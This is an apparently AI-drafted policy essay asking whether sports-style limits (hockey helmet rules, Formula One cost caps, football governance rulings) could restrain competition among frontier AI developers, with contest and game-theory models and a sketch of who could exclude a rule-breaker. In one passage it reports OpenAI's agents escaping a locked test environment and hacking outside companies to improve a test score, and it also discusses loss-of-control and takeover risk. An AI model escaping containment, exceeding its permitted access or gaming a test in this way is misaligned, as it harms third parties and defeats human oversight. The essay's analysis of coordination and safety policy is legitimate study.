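# Where the sports analogy fails for capping AI capability competition

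## How sporting limits work and why they are compared with AI

Most organised sports limit how competitors may try to win. Formula One caps teams' annual spending, distance runners may race only in shoes that meet a published specification, and professional ice hockey players must wear helmets. Competitors complain about these rules and a few cheat, but most obey, even when the rules slow them down. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said that AI might be advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, and more than a thousand employees wrote that competition discouraged any company from slowing down alone. Sports rule-makers also deal with rivals who would accept a limit if it bound everyone, so sport is an obvious place to look for ways to restrain AI. Whether those methods would work for AI depends on why they work in sport.

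### Helmets and antlers

The classic account comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about hockey helmets in 1973. Many professionals in North America then played without helmets, though they knew the danger. Schelling quoted a player who thought this was foolish but did it because the others did, and who expected no objection if the league made everyone wear a helmet. A player who wears a helmet alone is safer but loses a little vision or comfort, which gives opponents a slight advantage. If every player wears one, all are safer and nobody is at a disadvantage, because playing bareheaded helps only against opponents who wear helmets. So a player who would not choose to wear a helmet may sensibly vote for a rule that makes them compulsory. The National Hockey League adopted such a rule for new players in 1979.

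Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, generalised this point. When a reward depends on rank, one rival's effort to get ahead pushes the others back. If they all increase their spending by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change and the extra money is wasted. His favourite example is the bull elk. Broad antlers help a bull beat other bulls in the contest for mates, but they also slow him down among trees when wolves chase him. If every bull's antlers were half the size, the same bulls would still win and more of them would escape the wolves. Elk can't agree to such a limit, but Frank sees many ordinary rules as agreements of this kind between people.

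Formula One fits the pattern, though not perfectly. Secjure (2026) traces the sport's spending limit to years in which results followed spending power, the gap between teams widened and smaller teams came under financial pressure. The richest teams' spending had therefore won them better places rather than cancelling out. A limit in such a case takes a real advantage from the leaders, so they have less reason to vote for it than Schelling's hockey players had.

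### The basic terms

A governing body is the organisation that writes a sport's rules, licenses entrants and awards the title. In Formula One it is the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA). A cost cap is a ceiling on what a competitor may spend in a set period. The FIA (2026) caps certain costs of running a team, including developing, making, testing and racing the cars, and lets each team divide the money as it likes. Norton Rose Fulbright (2023) puts the ceiling for 2023 at $137.4 million, based on $135 million for 21 races plus $1.2 million for each additional race. The FIA also limits the computing that teams may use to simulate airflow. Homologation is official approval of a design before use, after which the maker may change the design only as the rules allow. Formula One engines, for example, need this approval from the FIA.

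A frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is a company or state body that builds AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, test or run an AI system. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training the same model on twice as much data takes roughly twice the compute.

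A capability cap is a rule meant to keep AI systems below a stated level of ability, or to slow their approach to it. It can limit ability directly or limit the inputs that produce it. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, includes both kinds. Under the direct cap, companies could not do AI research with the help of any model that scores above a set level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number. A cap on inputs might require a company to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making the next model more capable. That 5% limit is in effect a compute quota, a ceiling on the compute a competitor may use for a stated purpose in a set period. Third-party auditors, outside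 bodies with access to a company's records, systems or staff, would check that the company had reported its shares truthfully.

### The calls to slow down

Proposals to slow AI predate the present argument. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without much thought. She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning, for safety or ethical reasons, and that coordination need not mean a grand treaty that every party is tempted to break. An open letter in 2023 called for a pause in large AI experiments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought a pause made little sense at the time because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from the extra months.

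On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score better on a test. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and had long argued for speed, told a podcast afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

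The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They were employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists. A day later the count was 1,224, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter as companies, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.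 Schelling's players already had a league that could pass a helmet rule, whereas the signatories were asking for the means to make and enforce a comparable rule for AI.

Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release something better and take its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI applied much the same reasoning as the hockey player in its 2025 safety framework, where it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

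However, the cases differ in who gets hurt. A player without a helmet mainly risks his own head. In a model described by UChicago Harris, firms may keep racing even when they expect advanced AI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would harm them whether or not they took part, so each may as well try to win. The same model helps explain why some AI executives call for regulation while spending billions on development. They may sincerely want regulation, but wanting it will not by itself slow any company down.

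Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the letter's phrase in September. He gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI systems had begun to do a growing part of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and since about the summer this had made progress drastically faster. And the July attack had persuaded him that a swarm of agents just as badly behaved but more capable could, within 6 to 12 months, take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

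1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, so far as compliance can be verified.

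He said that pacing does not mean halting, and he hoped to gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Anthropic bound itself to the evaluators immediately, but the limits on speed had to wait for the rest of the industry.

Industry leaders responded warmly. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, recounts that Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind tied the essay to his own plan for a standards body that would test frontier models before release. That body is the closest equivalent in this exchange to a sport's governing body. Earlier that month, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had pressed for something similar in a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), calling coordinated pacing probably the only mechanism that could prevent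 a catastrophe. President Trump, however, refused on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Since October, the companies have done a little and proposed much more. Six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. The extent of the access is disputed, and thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not fully kept their promise, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

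On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He also announced two measures that Anthropic would take by itself (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (making a system do what its makers intend). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are seldom more than a few months apart.

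He suggested a longer waiting period for the law, 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, repeats this contrast from Reuters without emphasizing it, but one would expect it from Schelling's argument, since a company that will wait two weeks alone is ready to wait two or three months if every company must.

Critics doubt that the legislation Anthropic supports will match its public position. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who liked the essay but observed that Anthropic had so far backed only one federal bill, an industry draft that would override certain state laws and narrow the government's power to block dangerous models. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thought the waiting periods were too short to keep the industry from reaching full recursive self-improvement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative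 Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligent AI instead of pacing its development. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". A federal speed limit was still a proposal in early December. Punto Informatico notes that the incoming Democratic majority in Congress may improve its chances. However, the president can veto it.

### Four questions for a proposed cap

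Few writers seem to compare limits on AI with the rules of a sport. Chatham House's *What can financial regulators learn from Formula 1?* (2026) treats the sport's rules and penalties as a model, but for regulating finance. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to cyclists riding in the slipstream of American ones, which explains how followers keep up but doesn't concern rules that might bind them. In Washington, people mostly use the language of racing to argue against limits. Lawfare describes how politicians and companies invoke a race with China as a reason to regulate AI lightly. Other authors may well make the comparison directly, but since none of these sources does, it is safer to treat it as a hypothesis than as anyone's settled position.

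Sporting limits hold under four conditions. Each of them yields a question to put to any proposed cap on AI.

1. The prize is positional, which means that it depends only on doing better than rivals. The Formula One title goes to the team that beats the others, however fast its cars are, so a rule that costs every car a second a lap leaves the title worth as much as before. (Economists have a formal model of such contests.) If every frontier developer slowed down equally, would each still get what it is racing for?

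2. A single governing body controls the title. By entering the championship a team agrees to the FIA's financial rules and accepts the penalties for breaking them, and it cannot win that championship anywhere else. The rule-maker is not disinterested, though. Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Evaluation*, point out that athletics officials also want dramatic events that draw publicity. Who could exclude a developer that breaks the cap, and what would the developer lose?

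3. Outsiders can observe performance and inspect equipment. Laufer and colleagues give the example of the track at the Tokyo Olympics, which its builders made springy to help runners set records. They could have made it springier still, but World Athletics, the governing body, sets material specifications that separate a running track from a trampoline, and anyone with the right instruments can test a surface against them. What exactly does the cap limit, and can an outsider measure it without taking the developer's word?

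4. No rival state has its security at stake. Governments do care about medals, and some have run doping programmes to win them, but a country that comes second in the relay has no reason to fear for its safety. Would the parties keep to the cap if a rival state stayed outside it, or if one defected, breaking or leaving the limit while the others still observed it?

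## Check whether the prize depends only on rank

A rule that slowed every Formula One car equally would leave the title worth as much as before, because spectators mostly watch cars pass one another and few would notice that all of them were slightly slower. The teams might save money, since none would have to pay for the lost speed. They would lose only what depends on speed itself, such as lap records or an engineering advance that a carmaker hoped to use on the road, and these matter much less than the title. But people want AI systems for the work they do, so slowing every developer equally could lose a lot of useful work even if the ranking stayed the same.

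### A model of the contest

Economists often describe this kind of rivalry with a model that goes back to Gordon Tullock. Suppose n developers compete for a prize worth V, and each receives a share of it in proportion to its effort. Effort means anything that helps a developer get ahead, such as chips or researchers' time. Each unit of effort has a net private cost k, which is what the developer spends on it minus any income that it brings in regardless of rank. A developer whose own effort is x, and whose rivals' efforts add up to Y, earns

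Vx/(x + Y) − kx.

It gains by adding effort until the last unit wins only as much extra prize as it costs, which happens when VY/(x + Y)² = k. If all the developers are alike, Y equals (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives each one's effort in equilibrium:

x = V(n − 1)/(n²k).

Take a prize of 100, four developers and a k of 0.4 (all the figures are invented). Each developer chooses 46.9 units of effort, pays 18.75 for them and receives 25, a quarter of the prize, which leaves 6.25. Now suppose that a rule caps each of them at half that effort. Each still receives 25, because the shares have not changed, but it pays 9.4 less. This is the hockey helmet again, with a price on it. (A developer that broke the cap alone would do better still, so the saving depends on enforcement.)

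So far the model includes only competitors. Suppose that each unit of effort also benefits outsiders by s, through better medicines or cheaper services, and harms them by H. The cap removes 93.75 units of effort. Each unit removed saves a developer k and leaves outsiders worse off by s − H, so the cap raises the combined gain to developers and outsiders only if k > s − H. If s is 0.5 and H is zero, developers together gain 37.5 and outsiders lose 46.9, an overall loss of 9.4. If H is 0.3, outsiders lose only 18.8, and the overall gain is 18.8.

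The developers gain the same 37.5 in both cases, so their support for a cap is poor evidence that it benefits anyone else. Even in the second case, outsiders would have reason to object unless they received some of the saving. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that critics of the recent calls for pacing have similarly complained that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established firms.

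The value of k can also turn negative, when a unit of effort earns more from useful work than it costs. Developers will then expand until they run out of chips, electricity or staff, and the formula for x no longer applies. A cap then costs the developers money, so they have much less reason to vote for it than a racing team would.

The model does not account for differences in strength between developers, newcomers whom the cap may not bind, or effort that a cap postpones but may not prevent. Its worst omission is irreversible harm. H describes harm that builds up like pollution, where each unit of effort adds a little and people can tolerate it or clean it up. But a loss of control over AI might happen only once and leave nobody able to repair it. An H of 0.3 could stand for a steady nuisance or a tiny chance of ruin, and the formula treats the two alike. It also places all the harm on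 outsiders, although a catastrophe would destroy the developers' prize as well.

### What AI developers stand to win and lose

The rewards of AI fall into both classes, positional and absolute, and the losses need a class of their own.

| What is at stake | Kind | If every developer slows equally |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in the market | Positional | Shares stay roughly the same |
| Military advantage | Positional | The balance holds if rival states slow too |
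| Revenue from useful work | Absolute | Some of it comes later or never |
| Medical and scientific results | Absolute | They come later, too late for some people |
| Accidents | Shared loss | They come later, and may be fewer |
| Loss of control | Shared loss | Less likely if safety work uses the time |

Two heads of AI companies have suggested that the part of the prize that depends on rank matters a great deal to them. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so", and Dario Amodei said that he would prefer it. An executive who expected a joint pause to take away most of his company's reward would be unlikely to say he favored one. Still, the remarks did not commit either man to anything, and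 both also fear a disaster, so they may have been willing to give up real income for safety.

A market lead may not last long, though. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 reasoning model four months after OpenAI showed with o1 that such models worked. The leading companies now change places in the rankings every month or so. Military advantage depends more strictly on relative position, because a weapon's value depends on what the opponent has. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the military to adopt AI, arguing that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment.

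The same article contains some evidence that the prize depends partly on absolute capability. Users often treat AI models as interchangeable and choose by cost, convenience, response time or reliability, rather than always choosing the most capable. A developer in third place can therefore earn money by doing a job well, and an equal slowdown would cost every developer the income from jobs its models cannot yet do. Fudenberg and Koh assume this in the later of their two models, where both firms earn more when they advance together. But nobody seems to have measured how much revenue a frontier developer would keep if it lost rank.

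The value of a medical result clearly does not depend on rank, because a drug cures the same patients whichever company's system helped to find it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects that AI far more capable than humans would cure every disease and reverse ageing. His forecast concerns what such a system might do at the end of the race, so it gives little evidence about the value of next year's model.

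The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 caused shared losses, since it hit companies that had no part in the test, though the harm was small compared with those researchers fear. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a one-in-ten chance to catastrophic outcomes. These answers are opinions about something that has never happened, but they show that many specialists would put H well above zero.

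No sport is purely positional, so the contrast with AI is one of degree. Drivers die in crashes, and athletes and officials care about records, which is why the builders of the Tokyo track made it fast. Safety in sport usually favors a limit, though, because slower cars hit the wall with less force and the teams can all become safer without losing relative position. Limits can prevent records, which is a real loss, but a sport can reduce it by keeping separate lists for different equipment, and an unbroken record leaves people outside the stadium no worse off. AI has large absolute stakes on both sides. A slower developer may cause fewer accidents but may also deliver a cure too late, and most of the people affected do not sit on any rule-making committee. A proposal for a cap therefore needs an estimate of how much of what is at stake is absolute rather than positional.

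### Disagreements about the race

People who agree about these stakes can still disagree about how developers will behave, because they attach different payoffs to winning, losing and disaster.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known version of the pessimistic view. In its model, several teams try to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and μ, and each chooses a safety level between zero and one. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster. The term e measures enmity, and therefore how positional the prize is. If e is zero, no team minds who wins, and all of them take full precautions.

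When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. If the two teams instead keep their original enmity and learn each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival lowers its safety level to stay ahead.

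The main weakness of this model is that nobody can stop. Some team always finishes, each team chooses its safety level once, and a disaster is never worse than victory by a hated rival. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let each of two firms stop for good and see at once when the other has stopped. Information then helps, since a firm that stops can expect its rival to notice and follow. But competition for rank can still do harm by prolonging development. In one example, the prize grows at a rate of 0.3 while the danger starts at 0.2 and rises steadily. If the firms split the prize evenly whatever they do, development ends after about 1.0 units of time. If their shares depend moderately on who is ahead, it can continue until about 3.5.

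People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes these payoffs to advocates of racing and rejects them, partly because one side's racing makes its opponent more likely to race. A 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out when the description fails. Winning has value W, losing has value −W, and if neither side builds, both get zero. Whoever builds first loses control of the AI with probability q, and both sides then suffer a loss of D. Building alone therefore has an expected value of (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative once q exceeds W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

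With W at 10 and D at 90, one side's payoffs are as follows.

| Who builds | Risk of lost control 5% | Risk of lost control 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0 | 0 |
| This side alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both sides | −4.5 | −18 |
| The rival alone | −14 | −26 |

If the risk is 5%, this is a prisoner's dilemma, but at 20% it becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so on these payoffs neither should want to build while everyone else holds back.

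Much depends on the ratio of D to W. If winning is as good as disaster is bad, the threshold rises to 50%, close to the figure the essay quotes from an opponent, Hunter Ash. One commenter pointed out that a leader who expects victory to save him from ageing and death may value it very highly. A stag hunt also has a bad equilibrium. If the rival builds anyway, both sides face the same risk of disaster whatever this side does, so the risk drops out of the comparison. At a 20% risk, building is then better by 8 points, however large D is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the worst case, in which players race as if there were no danger. On the table's figures, holding back makes sense only for a side that thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to hold back when the risk is 20%, or 81% likely when the risk is 12%.

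Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result for two states that can either pause or race, where racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. If both states think a catastrophe would do enough harm, both pause out of self-interest. If they think it would do little harm and they are almost level, both race. In between, they may face a stag hunt, or the leader may want to pause while the state behind it gambles on catching up. This suggests that the game depends on what leaders believe about the danger. In their paper, which has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues argue that those beliefs are moving towards restraint, but most of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, and presidents may not share the views expressed in them.

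Arbel and Tokson argue that AI development is not a race, because it has no finish line. A lead brings some benefit until competitors copy the leader's methods, hire its researchers or train their own models on its outputs. For example, Anthropic has reported that three Chinese developers generated more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If leads fade this way, finishing first is worth little more than finishing a close second, and some of the benefit of going faster goes to competitors. The blog post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written before GPT-5, adds that nobody won a lasting advantage from inventing electricity, cars or computers.

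This argument works better against permanent supremacy than against competition itself. A company that falls behind for six months can lose customers and investors even if it later catches up, and in the contest model above, developers also compete for shares with no finish line. The more serious reply is that if AI improves itself and each improvement speeds up the next, a short lead could grow instead of fading. Amodei believes that such self-improvement is already under way, while Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of chips and electricity to limit it. Both sides are extrapolating, and a drafter should not assume that either is right.

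People who think a decisive lead is possible see the payoffs as close to all or nothing. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a country months behind might be left behind permanently. Ash added that AI differs from nuclear weapons because a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. If they are right, the prize depends on rank as much as a sports title does and is far more valuable, so each side has a strong motive to cheat on any cap. The best reply is that a decisive lead, even if possible, would bring its own risk. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that an AI that went from ordinary to overwhelming in days would give its makers no time to find and correct its faults. W and q would therefore rise together. Arbel and Tokson also doubt that even very advanced AI could disable nuclear forces that are not on any network, and they warn that a state that feared this might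 strike first. These arguments don't show that a decisive lead is impossible, but they make trying for one look like a worse bet.

### What a delay costs and buys

If every developer slowed down together, the rewards that depend on rank would stay the same. The slowdown would delay the benefits that don't depend on rank, but it would also lower the risk of a loss that everyone shares.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh make this comparison for two firms. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, so when both race at full speed their profits grow at α − β. Safety research advances at a fraction g of full speed. If both firms advance at that pace, they run no risk, but their profits grow at only g(α − β). Racing forever is therefore worse for both when the yearly chance of disaster, expressed as a constant rate, exceeds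 (1 − g)(α − β). If profits would grow by 4% a year at full speed and safety research advances half as fast, the threshold is 2% a year. In a purely positional contest, like the one between the racing teams, α would equal β, and any risk at all would justify slowing down.

The calculation counts only profits. Passing the threshold also doesn't guarantee restraint. At moderate levels of danger, the model has one equilibrium in which the firms race and another in which they hold back, and the racing equilibrium disappears only at high levels. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) found a comparable middle zone in an earlier model, in *To regulate or not*. If cutting corners makes a developer one and a half times as fast and the prize is near, safety rules improve the outcome only when careless development has a 33% to 78% chance of ending in disaster. Below that range, the group does better by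 hurrying, and above it, developers take care without rules. Those percentages would be a poor guide to a real cap, because the only harm from a disaster in the model is that developers lose their winnings. If a disaster could also kill outsiders, rules would be worth having at much lower risks.

Bostrom counts lives instead of profits. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. In his simplest calculation, people have on average 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it if they survive its launch. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40. That limit is high mostly because 1,400 years is so long, and it would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years.

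That calculation compares launching now with never launching, whereas a cap usually means launching later. On Bostrom's assumptions, a person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during each year of waiting. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile when it brings the risk below about 18%. A six-week delay, such as Anthropic has announced for its next model, would need to cut the risk by roughly a quarter of a percentage point if it held back the whole field. Reductions of that size are possible. When Bostrom lets risk fall gradually as safety work proceeds, the best delay is usually a few years or less, and it is longest when safety research makes slow but real progress. He would rather develop quickly and pause briefly before full deployment, when there is a working system to study. On this view, a cap that exhausted people's willingness to wait years earlier would come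 at the wrong time.

The result depends on whose lives count. In the preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he set aside the view that aims to minimise existential risk. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, and in 2003 he showed that on such a view even a very long delay could be right if it lowered the risk. Readers who care about their descendants will probably accept a longer wait than the optimal waits in his tables.

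In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) considers when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In his model, AI speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. People who are already rich gain little from another doubling of consumption and would lose everything in a catastrophe, so they should stop sooner. If AI also lengthens lives, they should tolerate far more risk, because extra years of life do not lose their value in the same way. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include the possibility that a pause makes AI safer. A correction to his code in August 2025 showed that a pause was the best choice in some cases that his original results had missed.

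In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) also estimates what reducing the danger would be worth. Jones points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita. Spread over twenty years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most of the cases Jones examined, it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year even with no weight given to future generations.

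This gives a rough limit on what a cap can cost. A cap that removed a 1% risk would be worth having if the lost growth and delayed cures cost less than 5% of GDP a year. If it removed only a 0.1% risk, it would justify a cost of about 0.5%. The benefit comes from safety work done during the delay, so a rule that slows development should also assign that work and provide resources for it. The compute shares in the AI Futures Project's proposal provide for that work, and they let companies keep earning money from their existing models.

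## Find out who could exclude a developer that breaks the rule

In the contest model above, a developer that is the only one to break a cap earns more than one that keeps to it, so a cap needs someone who can take that gain away. In Formula One, the FIA can do this because an excluded team cannot win the championship anywhere else. An AI developer excluded from an agreement would still have its models, chips and customers, so whoever drafts a cap needs to find out who could withhold one of these.

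### Where the FIA's power comes from

The FIA is a private association whose authority, according to Secjure, rests on private agreements rather than public law. It still has firm control over large companies, established in steps through its *General Regulatory Provisions* (2026).

1. The FIA owns the championship and admits at most 24 cars, two from each team, which makes a place scarce as well as valuable.

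2. It decides who may enter. Every team, including the reigning champion, applies each autumn for the following season and renews a permit called a Super Licence. A team cannot race until the FIA has accepted its application.

3. It binds entrants by contract. An applicant promises that it and everyone associated with its entry will obey the rules, and it accepts the FIA's officials and tribunals as judges. A team answers for what its staff do, and the FIA does not usually have to prove that anyone meant to break a rule.

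4. It awards the points, from 25 for winning a full-length race down to 1 for tenth place. It does not sell the broadcasts itself, because it has granted the commercial rights to a separate company. That company shares its income with the teams largely according to where they finish, so a team that loses points loses money too.

5. It can shut a team out. The FIA may withhold a licence, or suspend a team from every competition that it or its national member associations regulate. Even a fine has exclusion behind it, since a team that pays late automatically loses its right to compete until it has paid.

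The FIA seldom has to exclude a team. When Red Bull overspent in the 2021 season, it accepted a fine and a cut in its development time, according to Secjure. Teams accept penalties like these because they want to race again the next year.

Two details matter to anyone who wants to copy this arrangement. First, the FIA restricts newcomers before they compete. A new team must obey the cost cap and the limits on aerodynamic testing for the whole year before its first race, and a new engine maker must obey limits on test benches for four years. Otherwise a rich company could spend freely in advance and arrive with a car that existing teams could not have developed within the limits. Second, the FIA can change the rules for safety reasons without going through the commission on which the teams sit, although its World Motor Sport Council must approve.

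### Why a racing team needs its rivals

Expulsion hurts a team so much because a car has no value as a competitor without others to race. Neale (1964), in *The Peculiar Economics of Professional Sports*, called this the Louis-Schmeling paradox, after the heavyweight boxers Joe Louis and Max Schmeling. An ordinary company would do best if its competitors disappeared, but a champion boxer with nobody to fight would earn nothing, and he earns more against a strong opponent than a weak one. Neale concluded that a sporting contest is a joint product of separate firms, none of which can make it alone.

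Several of the FIA's provisions reflect this. The FIA may cancel a race if fewer than 12 cars are available. Each team commits to entering both its cars in every race and trying for the best position it can get. The FIA also lists competitive balance and the teams' long-term financial stability among the aims of its rules. OpenAI and Google seem very unlikely to accept a duty to keep each other solvent.

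Economists have since tested the related idea that spectators want evenly matched contests, and have repeatedly found that uncertainty about the result has little effect on demand. So a sport may depend more on rivals surviving than on their being evenly matched.

An AI developer does not need rivals in this sense. ChatGPT could answer questions just as well if Claude did not exist, and if every other developer closed, the survivor would gain their customers and could raise its prices. A developer can borrow ideas from its rivals, and a large customer may be more willing to depend on AI if it has a second supplier. But a developer could sell its product without these benefits.

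This removes one reason strong competitors in sport accept limits. A rich racing team has some interest in keeping poorer teams in the competition, whereas a leading AI developer gains when a weaker one fails. It also makes expulsion a much weaker threat, because a developer outside the agreement can keep selling the same service to the same customers.

The joint product also gives the strongest competitors leverage. A league is worth much less without its famous clubs, so those clubs can threaten to leave together and set up their own. Twelve of Europe's richest football clubs tried to form a breakaway league in 2021.

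### What a monopoly rule-maker must do to stay within the law

The twelve clubs, among them Real Madrid, Juventus and Manchester United, wanted to start a competition called the Super League. FIFA and UEFA, which govern football in the world and in Europe, threatened to punish any club or player who took part. The company behind the project sued in Madrid, and the Spanish court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, whether the governing bodies' rules were lawful. In December 2023, the Court ruled that the rules requiring prior approval of new competitions were unlawful because nothing ensured that FIFA and UEFA would use their power fairly (*The FIFA and UEFA rules on prior approval of interclub football competitions*, 2023). The Court did not say that they had to approve the Super League.

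On the same day the Court decided a similar case about skating. The International Skating Union could ban skaters, even for life, for taking part in an event it had not authorised, and they could challenge a ban only before a sports arbitration court in Lausanne. The Court upheld the European Commission's finding against these rules (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The rules of the International Skating Union on the prior authorisation*, 2023). It also agreed with the Commission's objection to the arbitration system, which the Commission said deprived skaters of effective access to the courts.

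Neither ruling abolished the power to exclude. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21 European Superleague Company* (2023), the judges accepted that a sport may need common rules, prior approval of competitions and penalties to enforce them. Their objection was to a conflict of interest. FIFA and UEFA organise competitions themselves and earn money from them, so they had a motive to keep a new competitor out. It did not help them that anyone could in theory set up a competition elsewhere, since in practice they controlled the clubs and players that it would need. A rule-maker in this position must meet several conditions:

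- It publishes clear and precise criteria before it applies them.
- It holds outsiders to the same requirements as its own events, and does not choose requirements that an outsider could hardly ever meet.
- It decides applications by a fair procedure, within time limits that do not themselves keep a newcomer out.
- It fits each penalty to the nature, length and seriousness of the breach.
- It allows effective review of its decisions.

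The competition law behind these rulings applies to any business, not only sport. If the leading AI companies set up a body that could keep a new developer off the European market, they would be judging their own competitors, as FIFA and UEFA did, and would probably have to satisfy similar conditions. Compute thresholds that only the founders could afford to meet, or a safety test with a secret pass mark, would be easy to challenge. The FIA has less of a conflict of interest because it enters no cars and leaves the sale of commercial rights to a separate company.

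### Who could exclude an AI developer

Nobody controls a title that AI developers must win, so to exclude a developer, an authority would have to control something else that developers need. There are four obvious candidates.

| Authority | What it can withhold | What the developer would keep |
|---|---|---|
| National government | Permission to operate, if the law requires it, and public contracts | The option of moving abroad |
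| European Union | Access to the EU market | Sales elsewhere and use inside the company |
| Chip makers and cloud providers | New chips and rented computing | Chips it already owns, and other suppliers |
| Industry body | Membership and a certificate | Nearly everything |

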